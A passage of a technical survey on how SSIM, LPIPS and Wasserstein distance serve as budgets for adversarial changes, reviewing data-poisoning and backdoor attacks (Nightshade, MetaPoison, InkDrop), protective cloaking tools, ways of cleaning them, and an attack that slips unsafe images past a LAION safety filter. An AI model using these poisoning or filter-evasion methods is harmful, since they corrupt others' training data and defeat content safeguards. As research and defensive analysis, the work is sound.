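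SSIM can also miss changes in colour, because programs often convert pictures to grey before computing it and many different colours share one shade of grey. *Understanding SSIM* shows three pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99. An attacker could give every picture in a class the same tint, which is easy for a network to learn and would barely count against an SSIM limit. Averaging SSIM over the red, green and blue channels, as Hameed and György do, would help. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of artificially coloured photos, SSIM matched people's judgements 58.1% of the time, l2 63.5% and LPIPS 65.3%.

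In uniform regions, SSIM penalizes changes to dark shades far more than changes to light ones. Changing black to a brightness of 2 out of 255, which is hard to see, lowers SSIM to 0.62. Changing white to 204, an obvious light grey, leaves it at about 0.98. LPIPS may have a different problem, with very faint noise. *T-MLA* reports that LPIPS and PSNR stop agreeing when pictures are nearly identical, and attributes this to the sensitivity of network-based measures to microscopic noise. LPIPS's rescaling step is a plausible cause, since it can magnify differences where activations are weak.

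Resolution also affects the SSIM score. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth gradient from dark to light with its mirror image. The structure term falls from 0.86 when the pictures are 256 pixels wide to −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16, because the window stays 11 pixels wide and covers a larger share of a smaller picture.

The concern with LPIPS is that its weights come from patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In NIGHTS, a newer dataset, people compared large synthetic images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that *R-LPIPS* (2023), a hardened variant of LPIPS, agreed with those judgments 71.6% of the time, against 96.2% for DreamSim. But NIGHTS tests similarity of pose, viewpoint, object shape and number of items, so a measure can do well on it and still be poor at predicting whether faint noise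 is visible in a large photo.

### Which properties of a distance they have

SSIM, DSSIM and LPIPS are all symmetric, so swapping the two pictures leaves the value unchanged. The basic argument that adversarial training defends against poisoning needs only this property.

Under the triangle inequality, the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. DSSIM violates this. For three windows that differ only in mean brightness, at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, DSSIM is 0.008 between the first two and 0.006 between the last two, but 0.027 between the darkest and the brightest, nearly twice the sum. Two successive changes that are each within the budget can therefore produce a total change far more than twice the budget. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) notes that the square root of 1 − SSIM also violates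 the inequality, although it satisfies it when SSIM is replaced by its brightness part alone or its contrast and structure part alone. LPIPS in its original squared form can violate the inequality too, but Laidlaw and colleagues' version satisfies it because it is a straight-line distance between two lists of activations.

A proper distance is zero only for identical images. DSSIM meets this condition for greyscale images, but not for colour images that a program first converts to greyscale. LPIPS can be zero for two different images, because they can produce the same activations in every channel that has a nonzero weight.

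### Searching for pictures that fool the score

In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed that LPIPS can assign a small distance to a large change. They added slight noise to a photo and measured the noisy copy's LPIPS distance from the original. Then they searched for an image no farther from the original in LPIPS that was as close as possible, pixel by pixel, to a completely different photo. Over 30 photos, the resulting images were on average 16 times as far from the original in l2 as the noisy copy was, and the printed examples look wildly different from the original.

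Running the same search in reverse, within a small l2 ball, they found pictures that looked almost unchanged but whose LPIPS distance from the original was 3.1 times the average distance between unrelated photos in their set. They also measured how fast squared LPIPS grows as a picture changes in different directions, and the fastest growth was about 112 million times the slowest. Because squared LPIPS grows with the square of a small step, a step in the least sensitive direction can be about ten thousand times as long as one in the most sensitive direction for the same score.

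Their remedy, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, colour changes and size reductions, each applied to both pictures. It also counts differences in the input pixels. This cut the first figure from 16 to 3, while agreement with people stayed about the same, at 69.2%.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested more measures on 12,227 of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons on which everyone had agreed. In each, they altered the picture that the measure ranked as closer, by at most about 4 out of 255 per pixel, to try to reverse the ranking. Among comparisons where the measure had originally agreed with people, the attack reversed 78% for LPIPS with AlexNet, 54% for SSIM and 24% for l2. The figure for DISTS, which also uses a neural network, was only 21%, so using a network doesn't by itself make a measure easy to attack. Changing a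 single pixel reversed 82% of the rankings for LPIPS and 67% for DISTS, but only 18% for SSIM.

Moving pixels slightly instead of recolouring them reversed 41% of the LPIPS rankings. Ghildyal and Liu selected 2,726 of the altered pictures in which they could see no change and tested them on other measures. These pictures reversed 31% of correct rankings by PIM, even though PIM is known to tolerate small shifts. They reversed 21% by E-LPIPS and 4% by a version of LPIPS redesigned for shifts. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the exact measure, but the attack's success rate varies widely between measures.

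For poisoning, the more serious error is a small measured distance between pictures that look different. Tao and colleagues assume that every change within the budget preserves the original label, but this can fail for an LPIPS ball. Someone who protects photos with an LPIPS budget may also see damage in them, because the optimisation favours any change that adds little to the LPIPS distance. The opposite error, a large distance for an invisible change, leaves some invisible changes outside the ball, as norm bounds do.

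There is also good evidence in favor of LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people how visible seven kinds of test-time perturbation were, and LPIPS tracked their answers well for all seven. Their attack, which searched within an LPIPS limit, cut the most robust classifier they tested to 2.4% accuracy with imperceptible changes. These results are compatible with those of Kettunen and colleagues, who deliberately looked for the largest visible change, because an attacker who only wants a wrong answer may not need a large visible change. LPIPS seems to describe the changes that existing attacks make reasonably well, but it is much weaker as a worst-case limit.

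### Replacements from 2025 and 2026

Newer measures are designed both to agree with people and to resist attack. Croce and colleagues began with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions, and trained its image half on altered pictures so that small changes no longer moved its output much. On NIGHTS, DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 0.5% when an attacker could change the reference picture by 4/255, while their best measure fell only from 95.0% to 87.2%. But on Zhang and colleagues' small patches, it fell from 74.7% to 29.2%, well below random guessing. Those patches are used to test noise and blur, which are closer to what a poisoner adds.

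In *BiRQA*, Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) feed a small network maps of local structure, texture and colour difference, including an SSIM map. They compared its scores with people's quality ratings for distorted versions of 81 photos, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the ratings. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the correlation for LPIPS fell from 0.89 to 0.24. With adversarial training, it fell from 0.94 to 0.60 for BiRQA and from 0.86 to 0.53 for LPIPS. BiRQA remains less accurate on some geometric distortions.

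A measure may not need a trained network to match human judgements, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) argues using one built from linear prediction. But a simple measure can still be fooled, since Ghildyal and Liu often reversed rankings by SSIM. Both newer networks are robust because they were trained against l-infinity noise, so the perceptual measure has some of the same limits as the norm ball it is supposed to replace.

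A developer cannot use any of these measures to find poisoned pictures in a scraped dataset by direct comparison, because the originals are not available. A filter can still compare new pictures with a reference collection, or classify them from a network's output. Croce and colleagues attacked a filter of this kind, which the makers of LAION-5B, a large public training set, used to remove sexual images. The filter recognised 99.6% of unsafe pictures, but only 28.2% after an attacker who knew only part of the system made changes of up to 8/255. An attacker with full knowledge got every unsafe picture through. Adding their hardened CLIP raised the 28.2% to 91.0%, but the combined filter accepted only 9.3% of harmless pictures that an attacker had altered so that it would classify them as unsafe. A photo's owner could use the same method to keep a harmless picture out of the training set.

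## Images altered within perceptual budgets, and attempts to clean them

Artists can download free programs that alter a picture within an LPIPS limit before they post it. An earlier program does the same for photos of faces, with a limit based on SSIM. The programs' makers report that models trained on the altered pictures fail more than nine times out of ten, and that the changes are acceptably faint. Other researchers have challenged both claims. How each program uses its perceptual score matters a lot, because papers often state a strict limit when the program enforces something looser.

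### Budgets, penalties and reported scores

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) use two hard budgets, which are limits that no altered picture may exceed. After every step, their program projects each picture back inside both. The first budget is an l-infinity bound of 8 out of 255. The second limits a function that recolours the whole picture, changing all pixels of one colour in the same way. The function may move no colour by more than 0.04 in any coordinate of LUV, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large. The program adds the two changes together, so a pixel can end up more than 8 away from its original value. Neither budget uses SSIM or LPIPS.

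A penalty forbids nothing. It adds the score, times a weight, to the quantity that the program minimises, so the program makes a visible change only if that helps the attack enough. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *InkDrop*, train a network to hide backdoor triggers in pictures by minimising

λ₁ · L_features + λ₂ · L_labels + λ₃ · ‖δ‖₂² + λ₄ · LPIPS(x + δ, x)

The first two terms are small when a classifier misclassifies the altered image as the attacker's chosen class, and the last two are small when the change δ is small. There is no hard limit on LPIPS.

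Three tools from the University of Chicago fall in between. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set a DSSIM budget of 0.007 for photos of faces. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, set an LPIPS budget of 0.05 for artworks, and Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, one of 0.07 for captioned pictures. All three papers write the budget as a strict condition, but the programs minimise something of this form:

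‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(t)‖² + α · max(0, d(x + δ, x) − p)

Φ is a network's activations, t is the picture whose activations the altered picture should imitate, d is DSSIM or LPIPS, and p is the budget. Under Glaze's budget of 0.05, a picture with an LPIPS of 0.04 adds no penalty. An LPIPS of 0.06 adds a penalty of 0.01α, but the total still falls if the extra change reduces the first term by more than that. A large α keeps the overshoot small, but the finished picture must be measured to confirm that it meets the budget. Below the budget, making the change fainter does not reduce Glaze's penalty, whereas InkDrop's penalty falls with every reduction.

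A third use of a score is to measure the images after they are finished, when it can no longer limit the changes. Shan and colleagues report that Fawkes changes a photo by an average l2 distance of 5.44. If they measured this with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it equals changing every value in a 224 by 224 photo by about 3.6 out of 255, and is less than half the 12.2 that an l-infinity budget of 8/255 would allow. However, nothing in the program would have prevented a larger l2 change.

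### Faces and artistic styles

Fawkes alters a person's photos so that a company that scrapes them cannot train a network to recognise that person. For each photo, Fawkes picks a photo of someone else whose face produces very different activations, then alters the original until it produces similar ones. A network trained on the altered photos links the person's name to the wrong activations. When the company runs the network on an unaltered photo of the person, perhaps from a street camera, someone else is a better match.

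These changes, which Shan and colleagues call cloaks, worked every time at a DSSIM of 0.007 when the person and the company computed activations with the same network. They worked less well when the networks differed, but when the person used an adversarially trained network, the company's network failed to recognise the person in at least 95% of clean photos. To test commercial services, the researchers uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one co-author and then tried 32 clean ones. With ordinary cloaks, Microsoft's service recognised none of the 32, but Amazon's missed only 34% and Face++ recognised them all. With cloaks from the adversarially trained network, none of the three services recognised any of the photos. This is strong evidence, but only for one face and for the services as they were in 2020.

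Cloaks lose most of their effect when the company also has clean photos of the person. Once more than 15% of a person's training photos were clean, protection fell below 39%, which is a problem for anyone whose friends post pictures of them. Cloaks also work better when the network has to tell more people apart, succeeding 68% of the time with two people and over 99% of the time with more than six.

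Glaze counters a different use of scraped pictures, the imitation of an artist's style. Someone with as few as 20 works by one artist can fine-tune an image generator to imitate their style in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Glaze uses a style-transfer program to repaint each work in a clearly different style, such as Van Gogh's, and then alters the original until its activations resemble those of the repainted version. Both versions show the same scene, so most of the change is in style.

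Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, on works by four living artists and 195 historical ones. They then asked artists to compare imitations of 13 of these 199 with the originals. At an LPIPS budget of 0.05, the artists rated the protection successful or very successful 93.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for works without Glaze. Quadrupling the budget to 0.2 raised the success rate by less than three percentage points.

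Glaze also works much better than Fawkes when the training data includes clean pictures. When only a quarter of an artist's works had cloaks, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' outputs. A face-recognition network either names the right person or doesn't, so a weakened cloak may make no difference, but any shift in the style a generator learns will show in its pictures. An imitation must also look good to be useful, so raters counted a badly drawn one as a success for Glaze even if the style was still recognisable.

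### Poisoned words, chosen targets and condensed data

Nightshade works against general-purpose image generators, which companies train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. A poisoner cannot outnumber all of these pictures, but only needs to outweigh those for one word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a training set of 600 million pictures, more than 92% of the nouns each appear with less than 0.04% of the pictures. To make a model produce a cat when someone asks for a dog, the poisoner collects ordinary captioned dog photos and generates some typical cat pictures. Nightshade then keeps the accurate dog captions but alters each photo until the activations it produces in a model resemble those from a cat picture.

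Shan and colleagues attacked four models. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures each. Across 121 objects and styles, 50 poisoned pictures per word gave a success rate of 70 to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. Putting dog captions on cat pictures had a similar effect but took 500 to 1,000 pictures. The poisoner doesn't need to know which model the victim will train, since 200 pictures made with one model worked on the others at least 72% of the time.

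The damage spreads to related words, so an attack on "dog" also affects "puppy" and "husky". When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 words with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL did worse on standard quality scores than a generator from 2017, even for words they had not attacked. This attack was much larger than the one on a single word. Its 25,000 poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the new training data, alongside 100,000 clean ones.

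MetaPoison is a targeted attack that can, for instance, make an image classifier label one particular bird as a dog. It keeps 24 networks at different stages of training, calculates how a small change to some correctly labelled dog photos would affect each network two training steps later, and adjusts the photos to make the networks more likely to label that bird a dog. When Huang and colleagues altered 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, freshly trained networks misclassified the target in 40 to 90% of runs, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. With 250 altered pictures, the attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time against Google's AutoML, a commercial service that hides its training method from customers.

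InkDrop attacks people who train on a condensed dataset, a small set of synthetic pictures that stands in for a large set of real ones. A malicious provider adds triggers to real pictures that a classifier already has difficulty distinguishing from the target class, labels them as that class, and condenses them together with genuine members of the class. Yang and colleagues used 50 synthetic pictures per class in their main tests on five datasets, and the trigger worked on 91 to 100% of test pictures. The LPIPS term compares each triggered picture with its original, so it affects what people would see when the attacker uses the backdoor. It puts no direct limit on the synthetic pictures, which are all the learner receives.

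### Whether people can see the changes

Shan and colleagues describe Fawkes's changes as barely detectable by the naked eye at a DSSIM of 0.007, and note that earlier work had called values up to 0.2 imperceptible. In *Oriole*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried the same budget and settings on 54 high-quality photos of at least three million pixels each, more than 300 times the size of those in a standard face dataset. They agree that the changes are imperceptible on small photos, but found them plainly visible on the large ones. A printed example shows a boy's face with wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots. They judged visibility themselves, without independent raters, and do not report how many of the 54 photos had such marks.

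The result is plausible because, in a photo with millions of pixels, a shadow or a spot can be far wider than one of SSIM's windows. Inside most windows, it is then an even change in brightness, which SSIM hardly penalises. If DSSIM is (1 − SSIM)/2, a budget of 0.007 allows an average SSIM as low as 0.986. Ignoring their edges, spots that cover a tenth of the photo could then brighten from mid-grey (128) to about 224 within that budget. Converting photos to grey before computing SSIM might also hide a purple tint.

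For Glaze, Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three pairs of original and cloaked works and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. At an LPIPS budget of 0.03, 94.3% were willing, and at 0.05, more than 92% were. At 0.2, where the researchers call the changes clearly visible, 32.8% were willing. One artist wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80% had already used watermarks or low resolution to protect their work online.

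So the 92% measures artists' tolerance of the changes, which some of them may have seen clearly. That is arguably the right measure for a tool that people choose to use on their own pictures, but it would be the wrong one for a poisoner who has to get pictures past a reviewer. A test of visibility would be closer to the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues ran for LPIPS.

The evidence for the other attacks is weaker. Shan and colleagues recruited 185 people to evaluate Nightshade, but asked them to rate the pictures that the poisoned models generated. The claims that Nightshade's poisoned training pictures look identical to the originals, and a similar claim for MetaPoison, rest on printed examples.

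In one test of InkDrop, Yang and colleagues report a PSNR of about 65 dB and an SSIM of about 0.13. On the standard definitions, these scores cannot both describe the same pictures. On the usual scale, 65 dB means that a typical value changes by about a seventh of a brightness step, which nobody could see. With changes that small, SSIM would have to be above 0.99, but a score of 0.13 means that the two pictures have almost no structure in common. In the same test, adding the LPIPS penalty raised PSNR by 1.4 dB and SSIM from 0.10 to 0.13, and the attack still worked every time.

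### Cleaning and working around the changes

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against attempts to remove its changes. Adding noise to the protected works or compressing them before fine-tuning lowered Glaze's success rating only slightly, to 87.4% at worst, because the generator learned to produce noisy or degraded pictures that raters did not accept as good imitations. Denoising or upscaling the generator's output improved the pictures, but the rating stayed above 85%. Shan and colleagues also trained the generator's network on protected works to make it more resistant to Glaze. This weakened the changes' influence on style but made the imitations worse, and the rating stayed above 88%.

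IMPRESS, a cleaning method that Cao and colleagues published in 2023, uses a side effect of Glaze. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, reproduces a Glazed picture less accurately than a clean one. IMPRESS makes further small changes to the Glazed picture until it matches its reconstruction, on the assumption that this also restores the original activations. A separate LPIPS cap limits how far the result can differ from the Glazed picture.

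The Glaze team replied the same year in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They ran Cao and colleagues' code on works by four artists, with Glaze at an LPIPS budget of 0.07, which they call the default, although the Glaze paper used 0.05. Their main objection is that Cao and colleagues had concentrated on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator had already learned. Imitations made after cleaning still contained many flaws for two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, and for two historical painters whose works have smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. IMPRESS also blurred unprotected works.

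The point about Monet and Van Gogh is fair, since the people who need Glaze are mostly living artists whose styles the generator has barely learned. But Glaze's makers support it only with example pictures they selected, without ratings from anyone else. They also object to a score that Cao and colleagues used, which checks whether a classifier assigns an imitation to the right genre. A very poor cubist painting still counts as cubist, so the score can overstate how well cleaning worked. The Glaze paper had used a similar score alongside its human ratings, and the team stopped using it in October 2023.

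Later studies were less favourable to the tools. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, cleaned protected works before fine-tuning, using simple methods such as adding noise and then upscaling. In their user study, such methods defeated every protection they tried, including Glaze, and a retest on Glaze 2.0 did not change their conclusion. Glaze may have held up better in its own team's upscaling test because that test upscaled the generator's output, after the generator had learned from the cloaked works. GLEAN, from the same year, uses a generative network to remove Glaze's changes. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a network to detect and remove Nightshade's changes.

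Chen and colleagues found a way to recognise people despite Fawkes without removing the cloaks. They assume the company has clean photos of the person and a copy of Fawkes. The company makes 20 cloaked versions of each clean photo, each imitating a different stranger, and trains on those. It then cloaks every new photo before trying to recognise it. On four networks, at a DSSIM budget of 0.008, this raised accuracy from 11–21% to 71–88%.

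The assumption is strong. In the main test, the company had 50 clean photos, and the same kinds of network recognised people more than 96% of the time when trained on clean photos. A company with that many would do better to train on them directly. With five clean photos, accuracy was at most a third as high.

Developers who train on hundreds of millions of pictures may prefer to filter out the poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues tested several filters on Nightshade. One removed pictures on which a clean model had an unusually high loss, and another removed pictures that did not seem to match their captions. Each caught 47% of the poisoned pictures while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean ones, and each lowered the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points. The caption check caught 89% of the poisoned pictures when the poisoner had only attached false captions. Replacing the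 captions with ones from another network didn't help much either, because that network still described the altered dog photos as dogs or something similar.

### Whether the type of budget affects removal

None of these studies isolates the effect of a perceptual budget on removal, because they differ in objective, model and budget all at once. A proper test would alter the same pictures for the same purpose, once within an LPIPS limit and once within a norm ball, with the changes equally visible to people, and then clean both versions in the same way.

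Some evidence suggests that a larger perceptual budget makes cloaks more visible but harder to defeat. When Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes against a company whose network was much more robust than the one that had produced the cloaks, protection fell to 64%. Raising the DSSIM budget from 0.007 to above 0.01 restored it to 100%. Chen and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, because they write that recognition accuracy rises with the DSSIM budget, but their summary formula makes accuracy inversely proportional to it.

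The program's goal seems to matter more than how it measures changes to the image. Shan and colleagues found that Fawkes and LowKey, another tool for faces, protected artistic styles poorly even with highly visible changes, because much of the change affected features unrelated to style. Glaze and Nightshade both use LPIPS, yet Shan and colleagues needed 800 pictures to poison a word with Glaze's method, compared with about 100 with Nightshade's.

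In principle, a known LPIPS budget helps anyone trying to remove the changes, because the original lies within that distance of any protected picture that meets the budget. A norm bound gives the same kind of help, and LPIPS is a poorer guide to the original, since Kettunen and colleagues found pictures at a small LPIPS distance that looked nothing like the original. Limiting how far the cleaning can change the picture doesn't guarantee a faithful result either. LPIPS in its usual form is a squared distance, so if Glaze and the cleaning method each stay within 0.07, the cleaned picture can be up to 0.28 from the original.

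Glaze deliberately gives a picture activations that don't match its appearance, so an autoencoder that works from those activations will reconstruct it badly. IMPRESS relies on this poor reconstruction, which probably has little to do with LPIPS. A change within an l-infinity ball that shifted the activations equally far might well have the same effect.

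## Wasserstein distance between two images

The l2 and l-infinity distances and SSIM can all register a one-pixel shift as a huge change, because they compare pixels or small windows at the same position in both images. The image-level Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how much light has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed it as a limit on an attacker's changes to an image. That paper and the later work correcting it attacked trained networks at test time and did not alter training data.

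### Moving light from pixel to pixel

Think of a grey picture as a pile of sand on every pixel, as high as the pixel is bright, and scale the piles so that they add up to 1. A transport plan Π is a table in which Πᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from pixel i of the original x to pixel j of the altered picture z. The plan must send out everything each pixel has and deliver exactly what the altered picture needs:

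Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ,  Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ,  Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0

A cost matrix C gives the price Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit from i to j. The price is usually the straight-line distance in pixels, so light that stays put costs nothing. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(x, z) = min over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

A distance of 0.1 means moving a tenth of the image's light by one pixel, or a twentieth of it by two. In an image with 1,024 pixels, this equals moving the light of about 102 pixels of average brightness by one pixel each.

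A row of four pixels with only the first one lit is (1, 0, 0, 0). Moving the bright pixel one place gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and moving it two places gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Both moves lower one value by 1 and raise another by 1, so in both cases the l2 distance from the original is √2, about 1.41, and the l-infinity distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first move and 2 for the second. For a single row, it can be calculated by adding up each image's brightness from left to right and summing the gaps between the running totals, a shortcut that *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses to explain its method. The original's running totals are 1, 1, 1, 1, and those of the altered rows are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1, so the gaps add up to 1 and 2.

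Wasserstein distance is larger for broad shading than for fine noise of the same amplitude. Suppose a picture 32 pixels wide is a uniform grey of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening the left half by 8 and brightening the right half by 8 moves about 3% of the light by 16 pixels on average, which gives a distance of 0.5. Making the same changes in a checkerboard pattern moves the same amount of light by only one pixel, which gives a distance of 0.03. The two changes are equal in l2 and l-infinity. SSIM rates the checkerboard as the larger change, with a score of about 0.48, compared with nearly 1 for the shading away from the line where the two halves meet.

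### Brightness and colour

A transport plan exists only if both pictures contain the same total amount of light. Wong and colleagues scaled every picture's total to 1, so a uniformly dimmed picture is at distance 0 from its original. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) divided all pixel values by 30 in the test pictures of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits. A poisoner could also dim every picture in one class by the same factor, which would give a network a brightness cue to learn instead of the content.

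Hu and colleagues closed the loophole by requiring the altered image to have the same total pixel value as the original, with every pixel between 0 and 1. This excludes even an imperceptible uniform brightening from the Wasserstein ball, whatever the ball's radius. SSIM, by contrast, hardly penalises clearly visible brightening.

Colour causes a similar problem. These attacks move light only within its own colour channel, so an attacker can shift one channel without the others. If a white pixel sits next to a black one, moving only the red light by one place leaves a cyan pixel beside a red one. The Wasserstein distance for this change is a third of that for moving the whole white pixel, though the coloured fringe may be easier to notice.

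Hu and colleagues scale each channel's total to 1 and add up the three distances, but the condition they state fixes only the picture's overall total. Taken literally, it would let an attacker brighten the red channel and dim the green one to compensate, without increasing the distance. Fixing each channel's total would prevent this, but it would also rule out every tint too faint to see.

### Projecting a gradient step

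Wong and colleagues used projected gradient descent, as Mądry and colleagues had with norm balls. After each gradient step to a point w, the attack projects w onto the ball by finding the picture z inside it that is closest to w in l2. A Wasserstein ball has no one-line formula for this projection, because checking whether z is inside requires a transport plan, which the attack must find along with z. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels in each channel, so an unrestricted plan has over a million entries per channel, and the attack needs a new plan after every step.

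To make this feasible, they solved a slightly different problem:

minimise ½‖w − z‖² + (1/λ) Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

subject to the plan's constraints and a total cost of at most ε. The second term is an entropy term, which is lowest when the plan spreads light evenly over many destinations. It is there to simplify the computation, because the best plan now has the form

Πᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · bⱼ

Instead of a million separate entries, the algorithm needs only one factor a for each source pixel, one factor b for each destination, and a single number ψ that acts as a price on distance. It adapts the Sinkhorn iteration, an older way to approximate Wasserstein distances by rescaling the rows and columns of a table, and repeats three updates:

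1. Rescale the rows so that each pixel sends out exactly the light it has in the original.
2. Rescale the columns so that the light arriving at each pixel matches z, while z stays close to w.
3. Compare the plan's cost with ε, raising ψ if the plan is too expensive and lowering it if budget is left over.

When the values converge, the projected image is z = w − (log b)/λ. To reduce computation further, Wong and colleagues let light move only within a 5 by 5 square around its starting pixel, which cuts the transport plan to 25 entries per pixel. Projecting 100 CIFAR-10 images still took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each, or 0.6 to 0.8 seconds in total.

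At a radius of 0.1, the attack cut an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 3%. A network adversarially trained against the same attack scored 80.7% on clean images and 76% under attack. Training for l-infinity robustness also gave some protection. A smaller network, trained to be provably robust to l-infinity changes of up to 2/255, scored 66% on clean images and 61% under the Wasserstein attack.

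### Two corrections to the attack

That 76% turned out to be due more to the attack than to the network. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested the projection on two random lists of 400 numbers that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one list onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but the Sinkhorn method left them between 0.27 and 0.44 apart, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the list was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method still reduced the distance to between 0.36 and 0.56.

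The entropy term causes this by favouring plans that scatter light in all directions. In regions of uniform brightness, most of that movement cancels out, so the plan uses up the allowed distance when one with much less movement would have produced the same picture. When Wu and colleagues allowed a distance of 0.5 on MNIST, the Sinkhorn attack's digits were on average only 0.11 from the originals. Each projection also pulls the picture back towards the original, so an attack with small steps makes little progress.

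Their own attack takes gradient steps on the plan instead of the picture. To project a plan, it subtracts a multiple of the cost matrix, adjusts each row separately so that its entries are non-negative and have the right sum, and checks the total cost. It finds the right multiple by repeated halving, which takes about 15 rounds. They also built a slightly weaker but faster variant, which they used for adversarial training. The table gives the lowest accuracy they measured with each kind of attack.

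| Data and radius | Network | Sinkhorn attack | Newer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Ordinary | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Trained against the Sinkhorn attack | 81.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | Trained against a newer attack | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | Ordinary | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | Trained against the Sinkhorn attack | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | Trained against a newer attack | 86.8% | 59.7% |
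| ImageNet (100 pictures), 0.005 | Ordinary | 38.1% | 7.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network that had seemed to score 76% at a radius of 0.1 really scored at most 41.2% at a radius of 0.005. On MNIST, training against the weak attack gave almost no protection.

The exact projection can make a pixel brighter than white. Clipping the excess reduces the image's total brightness, which leaves the distance undefined. Wu and colleagues therefore add a slower final correction that enforces the limits on both distance and pixel brightness. At a radius of 0.1, this correction raised the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 42.6% to 63.4%, so part of the uncorrected attack's strength came from pixels brighter than white.

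A small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee that a change looks natural. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their changes, unlike l-infinity noise, followed the shapes of the objects. Wu and colleagues could reproduce this only with a strong entropy term, which scatters light in a way that cancels out in flat regions and shows up at edges. The exact attack moves light at just a few pixels.

Hu and colleagues found that clipping was mostly harmless in the original attack, which often used less than half its budget, but pushed stronger attacks over the limit by 50% on average. They built the pixel limits into the Sinkhorn updates, took much larger steps, and followed the gradient itself instead of only its signs. They state each radius multiplied by the number of pixels, so 100 means roughly the light of 100 average pixels moving by one pixel. At 100, their attack cut the accuracy of Wong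 and colleagues' adversarially trained networks from 94% to 39% on MNIST and from 82% to 20% on CIFAR-10.

Networks that Hu and colleagues trained against their own attack scored 81% and 52% at the same radius. On CIFAR-10, accuracy then stayed at 43% as the radius grew from 200 to 1,600, probably because the attack had stopped finding better changes and not because the network could withstand an eightfold increase in radius.

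### How shifts, rotations and blur score

Hu and colleagues also measured some everyday changes to CIFAR-10 images. Shifting an image by 5%, 10% and 20% of its width gave average Wasserstein distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7. The Wasserstein distance grew almost in proportion to the shift, while the l2 distance only doubled from the smallest shift to the largest. A 5-degree rotation and a 3-pixel-wide blur each gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.8.

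These distances are sensible, but they are far larger than the radius of any ball that anyone can defend. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 1.0 corresponds to about 1,000 on Hu and colleagues' multiplied scale, and their network already misclassified about half the pictures at 100. Unsurprisingly, their training rarely helped against everyday changes. With a 10% shift, their CIFAR-10 network scored 84.0%, while an ordinary one scored 94.5%. Their training did help with the 3-pixel blur, raising accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5%. A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain a one-pixel shift of any picture also contains a vast number of other changes, and the network would have to withstand all of them.

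### Certificates from smoothing

Levine and Feizi proved the first guarantees for this kind of change. They describe the difference between two pictures by the light that flows between neighbouring pixels. If diagonal moves cost as much as going round the corner, the smallest total flow that turns one picture into the other equals their Wasserstein distance. They then apply randomized smoothing, the method that Hong and colleagues adapted to training sets, but add the noise to these flows. If the winning class has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

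ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p))

can alter the result, where σ is the scale of the noise and ρ uses straight-line distances. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, ρ is about 0.011.

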